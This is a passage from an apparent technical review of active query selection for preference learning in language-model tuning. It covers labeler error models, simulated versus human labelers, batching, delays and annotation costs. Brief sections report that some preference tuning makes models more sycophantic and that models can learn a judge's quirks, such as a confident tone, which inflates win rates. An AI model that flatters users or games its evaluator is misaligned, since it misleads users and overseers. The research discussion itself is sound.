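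Some selection rules are more exposed to this problem than others. The simplified APO and APL don't favor near-ties, while ADPO and rules based on ensemble disagreement do. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) prove in *S-EPOA* that disagreement-based rules favor near-ties when the ensemble's errors are equally large for every pair.

Mu and colleagues also had people watch pairs of clips from simulated control tasks, such as making a cheetah run as fast as possible. People chose the better clip less often when the two were closer in true reward. BTL also predicts a decline, so telling the two models apart would require checking whether accuracy falls to 50% before the difference in reward reaches zero.

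Testing this assumption is easier when the task has a known answer. *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* (2024) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, judge a point-counting task, and used their answers to estimate how their accuracy decays. Researchers have no independent measure of the reward difference between two chatbot answers, so they have to infer it from the same labels they want to test.

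The evidence from language models doesn't support treating weak preferences as pure coin flips. Participants in the memory study repeated 58.6% of their slight preferences, but there were too few cases to distinguish this rate from 50%. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, however, Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that removing low-confidence labels from their summarization data generally did not help reward-model training. If those labels had been random, removing them should have done no harm and might have helped. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, used only strong preferences, which left 291 of its 821 judgments.

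Careless labeling, by contrast, makes near-ties more valuable relative to clear pairs, because even a clear pair produces wrong answers that carry no information about the reward. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a labeler who considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise answers at random, however different the responses are. If η is 0.8 and the learner knows it, the information in a near-tie falls from 0.25 to 0.16, while at a reward difference of 4 it falls from 0.018 to 0.002. A developer needs to know which kind of error is more common before choosing a selection rule.

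Errors can also depend on how hard the responses are to judge. In a small validation study for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people compared model answers to coding prompts while taking the perspective of an assigned user. They agreed on 94.4% of comparisons for the original prompts and 40.0% for personalized versions, which were longer and often produced longer answers. The 40.0% figure is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of 43 points. BTL has no term for reading effort. If a reward model's uncertain predictions tend to involve long or technical responses, active querying will send people more of the pairs they judge badly.

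Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard model probably works for many comparisons where one response is clearly better. But a learner that favors near-ties avoids those comparisons.

### When people answer the chosen questions

*Asking Easy Questions*, a robotics paper by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), illustrates this problem with a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, when every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely. Under a common method called volume removal, the robot chooses questions so that each answer rules out as many hypotheses as possible. It would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second, because the answer halves the range, but few people could tell those speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the method's highest possible score.

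They propose choosing the question with the largest information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the person's reward were known.

Suppose all of a robot's hypotheses about the reward predict a 50:50 answer to one question. Its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, but knowing the reward would not reduce that, so the information gain is zero. For another question, half the hypotheses confidently predict "A" and the other half "B". The uncertainty is again 1 bit, but knowing the reward would remove all of it, so the gain is 1 bit. The second question is also easy for a person to answer, whichever hypothesis is true.

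Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had chosen each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behavior learned from those questions.

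The study shows that the choice of selection rule affects people, but it did not include random questions for comparison. In tests with simulated users, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal and only slightly fewer than random questions. The method also depends on a correct model of human error. A robot that uses the BTL model will overestimate the value of near-ties if people answer them at random.

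A simple remedy is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues extend BTL with a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. If δ is 1 and the options are truly tied, people would choose "about equal" 46% of the time and each option 27% of the time. A label on a near-tie then carries about 0.29 units of information, slightly more than the 0.25 under plain BTL, because people who can't see a difference no longer have to guess. Most of the bandit theorems, however, allow only two answers.

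*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets labelers skip pairs that are too similar to compare, and uses the skips to learn which kinds of pairs people can distinguish. It favors such pairs when selecting candidates, then queries the candidates on which its reward models disagree most. With simulated labelers who skipped close pairs, CLARIFY had the best average score on all nine control tasks at the lower of two skip settings, and on eight of nine at the higher.

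Hardly any published experiment on language models has people label actively chosen pairs of responses, with random pairs as a control, and then compares the tuned models. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) had people answer comparisons chosen by an algorithm in one of its conditions. About 40 people per condition spent five minutes answering questions about their taste in news, and the researchers then tested how well each method predicted their choices between 15 pairs of articles. The experiment shows that people can answer comparisons chosen this way, but it did not tune a language model. The PReF study with volunteers also lacked the random control.

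Cost is one reason for this gap. *ActiveDPO* (2025) explains that its updated model writes new responses in every round, and that paying people to label them would be too expensive. A reward model supplies the labels instead.

### Replies from theory

Some theorists have tried to relax the assumptions about labelers by choosing the labeler as well as the question, as Liu and colleagues do with their reliability factors. A label from someone with factor β carries β²p(1 − p) units of information, where p now depends on β times the reward difference. On a near-tie, a labeler with a factor of 1 provides 0.25 units and one with a factor of 0.25 provides about 0.016, which is 16 times less. At a reward difference of 2, the ratio is only about 7. Choosing good labelers therefore matters most on near-ties, which are the pairs that active rules tend to select.

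A more reliable labeler does not always provide more information. At a reward difference of 2, a labeler with a factor of 2 provides less than one with a factor of 1 (0.07 against 0.105), because the more consistent labeler's choices show which response is better but little about how much better it is. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a large number of labels, their estimate of the reward becomes as precise as the best possible design allows, and that choosing both comparisons and labelers works better than choosing only one of the two.

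In simulations of a conference-recommendation task, *Active teacher selection for reward learning* also found that choosing which labeler to ask earned more reward than asking a random one. A learner that picked labelers at random usually failed to identify the best option. The earlier *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) likewise assumes that labelers choose according to a known BTL-type formula.

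Reliability factors help only if labelers share a reward. Suppose most people on a project like detailed answers and a few prefer short ones. The model can fit the minority's labels only by rating those labelers as unreliable, so the learner stops querying them. The learned reward would then look more precise because the learner had dropped the people who disagreed. This could happen often, since Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disagreement.

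Theory on adversarial feedback assumes less about how labels go wrong. An adversary may change some labels in any way, so the results also cover correlated errors and changes over time. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies this setting when a minority of the labels are adversarial. It reviews an earlier algorithm for a fixed set of options without prompts, whose regret bound is the sum of the usual term for honest labels and a term proportional to C, the number of adversarial labels.

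This protects well against a limited number of bad labels, but not against a constant share. If 10% of 10,000 labels are bad, C is 1,000, while √T is 100. With four times as many labels, √T doubles but C quadruples, so the bound on the average loss per round does not approach zero. A bias that most labelers share also violates the assumption that bad labels are a minority.

A third approach tries to make people answer as the theorems assume. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people comparing short clips of behavior consider where each clip starts and ends, as well as the reward collected during it. A learner that counts only the collected reward will therefore draw wrong conclusions from their choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to bring people's answers closer to the learner's model in three ways: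 showing them quantities calculated from the true reward, training them to apply the model, and rewording the question. The first is only a proof of concept, because a developer who knew the true reward would not need labels. Rewording had significant effects only for some combinations of model and setting. The paper also notes that the models it compares mostly coincide when a response counts as a single decision, as it usually does for language models.

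Training labelers works best when the question has a correct answer, such as which of two responses contains fewer factual errors. When they judge length or tone, training replaces their taste with the developer's. OpenAI partly did this for InstructGPT by screening for labelers who agreed with its researchers, though even those labelers often disagreed with one another.

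## Whether a simulated labeler can stand in for a person

Most of the evidence on active querying comes from experiments in which a program supplied the labels, mainly because people cost much more. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a test bed for preference-tuning methods, 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 from crowdworkers and $6 from language models set up to imitate them. Whether results from simulated labelers carry over to people depends on which features of human judgment the program reproduces and whether the missing ones affect which comparisons are worth buying.

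### Four kinds of simulated labeler

The simplest simulated labeler is a formula, such as the BTL probabilities that Verma and colleagues used to test Neural-ADB. It makes random errors, more often near ties, as the theorems assume. But it has a single reward, never misreads a response, and answers a repeated question independently each time. Experiments with such a labeler can't test the theorems' assumptions, but they can show that an algorithm works when those assumptions hold, even if the proven bound is too loose to be useful.

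When a reward model serves as the ground truth, it scores real text, so the learner is tested on the features of real responses. If its developers trained it on human comparisons, it also reflects some of the preferences that most labelers share. However, it combines the preferences of people who disagree into one score. Many experiments also remove the randomness by always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, which makes near-ties unrealistically easy to resolve. At a reward difference of 0.1, a BTL labeler picks the better response 52.5% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 1,100 labels to be right with 95% probability, while a deterministic reward model needs only one. Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing each label from the BTL probability.

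A language-model judge reads both responses and can follow written guidelines, as an annotator would. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators, like crowdworkers, preferred longer answers. The simulated annotators also favored the response shown first in the prompt and responses written by the same model as the judge. Using a single judge is like having one person label the entire dataset, because the judge's preferences affect every label and it mostly gives the same answer when asked again. Melikidze and colleagues used a judge to compare selection rules under controlled conditions, and state that they did not intend it as a full replacement for human judgment.

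The fourth kind replays stored human labels. These contain real disagreement, carelessness and bias, but the learner can choose only pairs that someone has already labeled. New responses have no stored labels, so replay can't be used to test the online methods behind the largest reported savings.

A learner that replays a stored dataset usually can't get a new label for a pair it has already queried, but APO's theorem assumes a fresh, independent label each time. If 55% of people prefer one response, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to identify it with 95% probability. A single stored label is wrong 45% of the time, and repeating the query can't correct it. The original project also chose the order in which people labeled the pairs, so a replay can't show how they would tire or improve if the learner chose the order.

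### The main experiments by labeler

The table sorts the main experiments by who supplied the labels. "Variant" means that a theorem covers a related algorithm but not the exact one in the experiment.

| Experiment | Labeler | People in the final evaluation | Rule covered by a theorem | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, Neural-ADB | BTL formula | No | Yes, but the proof appears to contain an error | Better |
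| Das and colleagues, film reviews | Sentiment classifier treated as truth | No | Variant | Better |
| Liu and colleagues, SEA | Reward model; in a second test, a judge | No | No | Better |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model with BTL noise | No | No | Better |
| Feng and colleagues, PILAF | Reward model | No | Variant | Better |
| Oh and colleagues, APL | Reward models | No | No | About equal |
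| Oh and colleagues, APL | GPT-5-family judges | No | No | Worse |
| Muldrew and colleagues, APL | Judge | No | No | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DTS, MaxMinLCB and InfoMax | Judge | No | Variant | Worse after DPO |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS and DeltaUCB | Judge | No | No | Better |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF | Language models playing users | Volunteers, without a random control | Variant | Better |
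| Das and colleagues, dialogues | Stored labels | No | Variant | Better |
| Gleave and Irving | Stored human labels | Held-out human labels, for a reward model | No | Equal |

None of these experiments had people compare a language model tuned on actively chosen labels with one tuned on random labels. Neural-ADB is the only rule tested in roughly the form its theorem describes, and that experiment used random feature vectors instead of text.

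### What AlpacaFarm checked

A simulated labeler can be accurate by giving the labels that people would give, or by leading a researcher to the same ranking of methods that human labels would. Dubois and colleagues tested both kinds of accuracy, using models from 2023.

Researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept those who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three workers on 65% of pairs. Another worker agreed with that majority on 66%, so by this measure GPT-4 was about as good as a person.

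Similar agreement rates can come from very different errors. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and each worker picks the more popular response 74% of the time, which would produce the 66% agreement. A program that always picked the popular response would then match the three-person majority on about 83% of pairs. GPT-4's 65% agreement would mean that it usually picks the wrong response on about 27% of pairs. Workers' errors are at least partly independent, so asking several workers corrects many of them, but GPT-4 mostly repeats its errors when asked again. A new GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three other GPT-4 labels in 10% of cases, compared with 35% for people.

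Stronger judges have appeared since, but a higher overall agreement rate would not show how often they agree on near-ties. If 40% of pairs are near-ties, 65% overall agreement could mean 65% on every kind of pair, or 50% on near-ties and 75% on the rest. In the second case, most of the labels collected by a learner that mostly queries near-ties would be no better than chance.

To make their simulated labels more like human ones, Dubois and colleagues built 13 annotators from different models, prompts and examples, and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. They then tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, in two pipelines. One used simulated labels for both training and scoring, and the other used human labels for both. Both pipelines ranked four methods that learned from comparisons in the same order. Across a larger set that included finished models such as GPT-4, the rank correlation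 between the two pipelines was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

The single GPT-4 prompt matched people more often than the noisy annotators did, but it did worse on this second test. When it supplied both the labels and the scores, picking the best of 1,024 responses with a reward model scored much higher than tuning with PPO, whereas people had ranked PPO higher, at 55.1% against 50.7%. Too much optimization against a reward model eventually lowered the win rate with human labels and with the noisy annotators, but not with GPT-4's labels.

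These tests compared learning methods, not query rules, and all the methods were trained on comparisons between responses sampled from the same starting model. The four methods differed by up to 17 points when people scored them, so the ranking was fairly easy to reproduce. In the simulation, PPO and best-of-1,024 were 1.8 points apart, and each win rate had a standard error of about 1.8. An evaluation of this size could easily miss a difference of a few points between two query rules.

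The added noise may also be the wrong kind for testing query rules. Flipping a quarter of the labels is equivalent to answering half of the questions at random, regardless of how close the responses are. This reduces the information in a near-tie from 0.25 to 0.0625, and in a pair with a reward difference of 4 from 0.018 to 0.0004. One near-tie is then worth about 150 of those clear pairs, instead of 14. The 13 annotators probably disagree more often on close pairs. If people make most of their mistakes on such pairs, the random flips overstate the advantage of querying near-ties.

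### How a correct labeler can reverse a ranking

A constructed example shows why accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate ranking of query rules. A learner has 1,000 prompts with two responses each. On 800 prompts, one response is clearly better, and the learner already picks it 80% of the time. On the other 200, the responses are close, and the learner picks no better than chance. It can request 200 labels, each replacing its pick for that pair.

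The simulated labeler always chooses the better response. People choose it on 95% of the clear pairs and choose at random on the close ones. The table gives the expected increase in the number of pairs that the learner orders correctly.

| Labeler | Querying only the close pairs | Querying at random |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | +100 | +52 |
| People | 0 | +24 |

The simulated labeler makes no mistakes and agrees with any one person on 86% of pairs, but it reverses the ranking of the two rules. A second simulated labeler, with the same error rates as people but independent errors, would agree with any one person on only 82% of pairs but would rank the rules correctly, so it would be the better choice here despite its lower agreement.

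Random querying stays ahead until people pick the better response on more than 65% of the close pairs, so the reversal doesn't require them to guess on every one. The table counts all pairs equally. If it measured reward instead, ordering the close pairs correctly would add little with either labeler.

Some simulated datasets leave out the near-ties that matter in this example. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, a study of tuning on rankings, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) had a reward model score five responses to each prompt and kept only rankings in which neighboring scores were well separated. A pool filtered this way would contain few near-ties, so it couldn't be used to test whether a rule that seeks them works. The filter is still a reasonable way to get clean training data, and the study was not testing active querying.

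### What happens when the labeler changes

No experiment in the table tested the same query rules with both human and simulated labelers. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who swapped one simulated labeler for another by replacing SEA's reward model with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. SEA stayed ahead of passive online DPO, but the two rival methods, APL and XPO, traded places relative to the passive method. XPO had done worse than the passive method at the larger model sizes with the reward model but finished ahead of it with the judge, and the passive method eventually overtook APL.

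Liu and colleagues consider the judge more realistic because its answers are somewhat random, unlike the reward model's. But the judge also has different preferences, so the experiment can't show whether the randomness or the preferences caused the change. Either way, a researcher who had tested APL with only one of the two labelers could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

Oh and colleagues' results also vary by labeler. APL had the higher average win rate in 10 of the 21 combinations with reward models and in none of the 6 with GPT-5-family judges. If those 10 wins were scattered at random among all 27 combinations, none would fall among the 6 about 4% of the time. The combinations also differ in task and model, so this is only a hint that the labeler matters.

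*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for simulated robot control, offers a more systematic way to study this. Its simplest labeler always prefers the clip of behavior with more reward. Five others each have one added feature:

- drawing labels from the BTL formula;
- flipping 10% of labels;
- skipping a pair when neither clip shows enough of the desired behavior;
- answering "equal" when the rewards are close;
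- giving more weight to the end of a clip.

The two labelers that made random errors often led to poor results, but a four-legged robot learned to walk better from the labelers that skipped pairs or answered "equal" than from the perfect labeler. An imperfect labeler can therefore be more useful than a perfect one if it differs by not always picking a winner.

The benchmark's comparison of query rules also used the walking robot. Rules that picked uncertain pairs did better than uniform selection. A rule that spread queries across the available clips did no better than uniform selection, and it made selection slower. The simplified APO is more similar to this rule than to the uncertainty rules, because it also spreads its labels over feature space.

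With the labeler that can answer "equal", the uncertainty rules received more "equal" answers than the others and still produced better walking. This result may not support asking people about near-ties, because the simulated labeler's "equal" is reliable information, given only when the reward difference is below a fixed threshold. A person who had to choose one clip might just guess.

*B-Pref* concludes that the effect of design choices varies with the task. It does not establish that human-like faults change which query rule is best. Its method of adding one fault at a time would suit language models well, particularly with a labeler that chooses at random whenever the reward difference is below a threshold. None of its six labelers does this, although the BTL labeler chooses almost at random when the rewards are nearly equal.

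### Training and scoring with the same judge

Liu and colleagues also used the labeler to compute the final win rates, as did Oh and colleagues. One passage in their paper describes a separate judge for evaluation, but in the experimental setup, the labeler scores the tuned models.

A simulated labeler is reasonable for measuring how quickly a learner picks up a given set of preferences, such as how many labels it needs to learn a particular reward model's rankings. The win rate is a flawed measure of how good the language model is, though, because matching the labeler's quirks also raises it.

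With an efficient query rule, the model can also learn those quirks faster. Suppose a judge's score is the quality of a response plus a bonus for sounding confident. An active rule raises quality by 1 point and the bonus by 1.5, while random selection raises quality by 1.2 points and the bonus by 0.5. The judge's score rises by 2.5 points with the active rule and 1.7 with random selection, but readers who don't care about a confident tone would prefer the model tuned on random pairs.

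Dubois and colleagues measured how large such a discrepancy can be. They used PPO to tune a model on labels from their noisy simulated annotators and compared it with the same model before preference tuning. The table gives win rates against an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Scored by simulated annotators | Scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 46.8% | 43% |
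| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | not reported | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | not reported | 55% |

Tuning on labels from simulated annotators raised the win rate by 10 points when those annotators judged the results, but people saw no improvement. Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off in which noise makes a simulator better at ranking methods but worse at training a model for people to use. A simulator can thus rank methods correctly and still be badly wrong about how much each one gains. Similarly, even if people would also favor Asghari and colleagues' information-directed method, its tenfold saving in labels need not hold with human labelers.

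The reward model used for scoring can also shape the training data, even when the labels come from people. In the dialogue experiment, Das and colleagues appear to have replayed the dataset's stored choices, but they selected the training pairs with the same reward model that later scored the final policies. They drew only from pairs in which the chosen response scored at most 1 point below the rejected one. Real annotation would include pairs on which the person's choice strongly contradicts the reward model, but this training set excluded them.

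Benchmarks with known answers avoid this circularity. Oh and colleagues needed them to detect models that had collapsed but still had high win rates. However, a math test doesn't measure which answers people like.

Scoring with a second judge helps only where its biases differ from the first judge's. The UltraFeedback labels that Melikidze and colleagues used to check their judge also came from a language model. If both models favor long or confident answers, that shared bias raises the agreement rate.

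## Whether the querying loop fits a real annotation operation

APO picks a pair, receives its label, refits the reward model, and only then picks the next pair. A developer with dozens of annotators has to assign pairs to all of them at once, and the language model they judge changes every few weeks.

### How developers say they collect comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model for an early Anthropic assistant. At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two responses, and continued the conversation from the more helpful one. Most of the helpfulness comparisons came from fixed models, but the last 22,000 came from tuned models that Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly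 better, though Bai and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers' own work probably improved over the same period.

Meta used a similar scheme on a larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It gathered new comparisons on the latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared single messages inside longer dialogues that involved tool use, and edited a message if both options had major problems. Meta gave them harder tasks as the model improved.

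APO could not have chosen the prompts in the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects, because annotators wrote them. A learner could still have chosen the responses, but the annotator would have had to wait while it did so. Some of Anthropic's models generated several responses, usually 16, and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers pointed out that these models were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay.

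These developers also placed little value on near-ties. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest level of preference. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, Meta removed pairs of similar responses from the Llama 3 data before training the reward model. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they rated "negligibly better" or unsure. With a rule that favors near-ties, developers would pay for many labels that such pipelines discard.

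*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and detailed account, covering 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline takes prompts from user conversations, removes private or unsafe material, and drops prompts whose embeddings are close together. It then limits any one character to 3% of conversations and reserves at least 10% for opening turns. These steps spread labels over feature space, much as the simplified APO does, but without a reward model or any uncertainty estimate. Nie and colleagues also favor prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely between responses, but they use these for reinforcement learning, where the reward model supplies the feedback.

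Outsiders can't tell how common active querying is inside companies. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details for Claude and Llama 2 are not fully accessible. On how much preference data Llama 3 used, *Decoding Alignment* quotes only general statements about more and better data. For Llama 4, it quotes a description of classifiers that select "high-quality prompts and responses", which could cover many selection rules.

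### Released models that skip the labeler

Some developers now get preference pairs without asking anyone. Melikidze and colleagues report that the developers of two released models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, used delta learning, which always marks a larger model's response as preferred. For Olmo 3, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). As that paper's title says, such tuning can make a model more inclined to agree with users, even if the data has nothing to do with agreement. Because the preferences follow a fixed rule, no labeler can reject a response for sycophancy.

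Olmo 3's developers used both fixed-rule pairs and judge-labeled pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they first tried to improve their older judge-labeled data by generating responses with better models, but saw no gain. Judged pairs helped once they made sure the two responses differed enough in quality, and combining these with the fixed-rule pairs worked better still.

The saving in labels can be large. Geng and colleagues built each of their weak datasets from 264,806 pairs. At the prices Dubois and colleagues paid in 2023, labeling that many pairs would have cost about $79,000 with crowdworkers and about $1,600 with language models.

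### Labels that arrive in batches

Bai and colleagues' last 22,000 comparisons came in about five rounds, while APO would have refitted its model after each one. The effect of collecting answers in rounds depends on the selection rule. It doesn't hurt the simplified APO, whose questions don't depend on the answers as long as the features stay fixed. But Zhao and Jun's greedy rule and rules based on ensemble disagreement use the answers to choose the next question.

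Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, work out the price of batching for a fixed set of options without prompts. Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of remaining options equally often in each batch, then drops any option that clearly loses to another. With T comparisons in B batches, its regret bound contains a factor of

T^(1/B).

For 22,000 comparisons this factor is 22,000 with one batch, 7.4 with five, and 2.7 with ten. About log T batches are therefore enough to come close to the best bound for a learner that adapts after every label. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor, apart from a possible reduction by B². However, the batches in their algorithm have to grow. With five batches, it compares each remaining pair 7 times in the first, 54 times in the second and about 400 times in the third, whereas an annotation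 team of constant size delivers about the same number of labels every week.

Prompts make it harder to predict how many batches a learner needs. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies a learner that sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons. With d features and T labels, the usual regret is about √(dT). If contexts (here, prompts) can arrive in any order, using M batches adds a term of dT/M, so the learner needs about √(dT) batches to keep regret near its usual level. For ten features and 22,000 labels, that is about 470 batches. If contexts are random draws from a suitable fixed distribution, the number needed is of order log log(T/d²), or about two.

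A chat service falls between these cases. Opening messages may resemble random draws, but every later prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so the distribution of prompts changes with each new version of the model.

### Labels that arrive late

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, let each label arrive after a random delay. The learner waits up to M rounds for a label, and a share ρ of the labels arrive within that window. In the notation used for APO, the regret bound is

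(M/ρ) · κ · d√T.

If 90% of labels arrive within 100 rounds, the delay multiplies the bound by 111. In a weekly operation like Anthropic's, about 4,400 labels would be outstanding at once. With ten features and 22,000 labels, the bound would then allow an average loss of about 300 per round, even without κ, so it guarantees nothing. The delay penalty is milder in *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2024), an earlier result for a setting without prompts. Delay multiplies that regret bound by 1/τ₁², where τ₁ is 1 if there is no delay, so a τ₁ of 0.5 makes the bound four times as large.

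Part of Wang and colleagues' difficulty comes from their loss function, which treats a missing label as a win for the second response, then gives the labels that arrive extra weight, 1/ρ, to correct the bias. This suits online advertising, where a purchase that hasn't happened yet looks the same as no purchase. An annotation team knows which labels are outstanding and can leave them out of the fit, which causes no bias if the delay doesn't depend on the answer.

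Wang and colleagues also update the information matrix as soon as they send out a question, since they already know the pair's features. The uncertainty b for similar pairs falls at once, so the learner doesn't fill a batch with near-duplicates. Das and colleagues could have used the same update in their batched experiments.

### Refitting after every label

APO's theorem assumes a new best fit to all the labels in every round, so the total computation over T rounds grows like T² log T. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, replace this with a method that uses each label once. It keeps only the current estimate θ and a matrix H̃ that summarizes the earlier labels. When a label y arrives for a pair with feature difference z (y is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise), the method updates the estimate by

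θ_new = θ − η · H̃⁻¹ · (σ(z · θ) − y) z,

where η is a step size, and then pulls the result back within the allowed length. A surprising label moves the estimate further than an expected one, and directions with many earlier labels move less. Total computation grows only like T. The suboptimality gap is still of order d√(κ/T), so the shortcut costs nothing in the bound apart from constants and logarithms.

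Li and colleagues tested this on a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, using the 4,096 features from its last layer. Each method received 6,400 labels from a stored dataset, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Choice of pairs | Fitting method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s |
| Most uncertain | Standard | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s |
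| Random | One pass | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s |
| Most uncertain | One pass | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty added only about 2% to the time, because the responses already existed. Li and colleagues say their method matches passive learning with 21% of the labels. But random selection with the same 6,400 labels came within 1.5 points of their method, so most of that saving seems to come from the flat learning curve rather than the choice of pairs.

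The one-pass method also saves little money in this setting. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, the 58 minutes it saved on four processors are worth about $12, while 6,400 crowd labels would cost about $1,900. Refitting is a serious expense when a developer retrains the whole network, but the one-pass guarantee doesn't cover that case because it assumes fixed features. A developer who switches to a new base model also needs the old labels to refit on the new features, and so can't discard them after one use.

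### When the model moves on

Nie and colleagues measured how quickly preference data goes out of date. They trained reward models on all the data collected up to each of four dates in 2024 and tested each model on all four batches. The table gives accuracy in percent for comparisons based on stored conversations.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
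|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every model did much worse on batches collected after its training data. In live chats, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and about 50% on the later ones, which is no better than chance. If the test pairs overlap with the training pairs, memorization explains part of this drop.

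An active learner faces this problem at the start of every round, when it has to choose among the new model's responses using a reward model trained on older models' responses. Its uncertainty estimates can still be useful if they rise on unfamiliar responses, but they have to be reliable where the reward model is least accurate.

Old labels still had value, since the December model was as accurate on the September batch as on its own batch. *Llama 2* gives another reason to keep old data. Its third version was trained only on responses from the second and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data fixed such problems.

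Actively chosen data may also be hard to reuse, because the learner picks it to fill gaps in one particular model. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) tested this on text classification and on finding names in text by training one type of model on examples chosen by another. The model trained on these examples did not consistently do better than it would have with random ones.

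No published experiment appears to have repeated this test on preference data. The closest evidence is in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), which tuned Qwen2-1.5B on preference data designed for a different model, OLMo2-1B. This raised Qwen's average on seven benchmarks by 3.18 points, while pairs made by the Olmo 3 rule raised it by only 0.17. Neither dataset was chosen by an active learner, but the results show that preference data can carry over from one model to another, and that a fixed rule that helps one model may do little for the next.

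Some selection rules should transfer between models better than others. ADPO queries pairs for which the policy's implied rewards are close, and these pairs will differ for another policy. DRTS selects for large differences in quality between responses, which depend less on the model being tuned. Its success in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues is consistent with this, because the ensemble that chose the pairs was separate from the model trained on them.

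### When a saved label pays for itself

Suppose random selection needs s times as many labels as active querying to reach the same result. Let p be the price of a label, g the added cost of generating and selecting responses for each label, n the number of labels the active learner buys, and F the cost of building and maintaining the system. Active querying pays when

(s − 1) · p > g + F/n.

In Melikidze and colleagues' system, g comes from generating 30 responses to each prompt, while random selection needs only two. If a response has 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, the 28 extra responses add 1.4 cents per label. The table shows what share of the labels active querying must save to cover this cost, excluding F. The first two label prices are from Dubois and colleagues in 2023. The third assumes an expert who earns $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a comparison.

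| Labeler | Price per comparison | Share of labels it must save |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | $0.006 | 70% |
| Crowdworker | $0.30 | 4.5% |
| Expert | $20 | 0.07% |

DRTS did better with at most 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. That is at least 83% fewer pairs, so DRTS would save money even if a judge labeled them. A method that halves the number of labels would save money only if people did the labeling. APL took 20 times as long as random selection, and its extra computing time costs about 14 cents per cycle at $3 per processor-hour. That is less than half the price of one crowd label, but about the same as 24 judge calls.

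Fixed costs matter more for smaller projects. If an engineer paid $15,000 a month takes one month to build the system, it must save 750 expert labels, 50,000 crowd labels or 2.5 million judge calls to break even. Waiting time also matters if annotators chat with the model live. Ten extra seconds per comparison cost 5.6 cents for an annotator paid $20 an hour, which is four times the cost of the extra responses.

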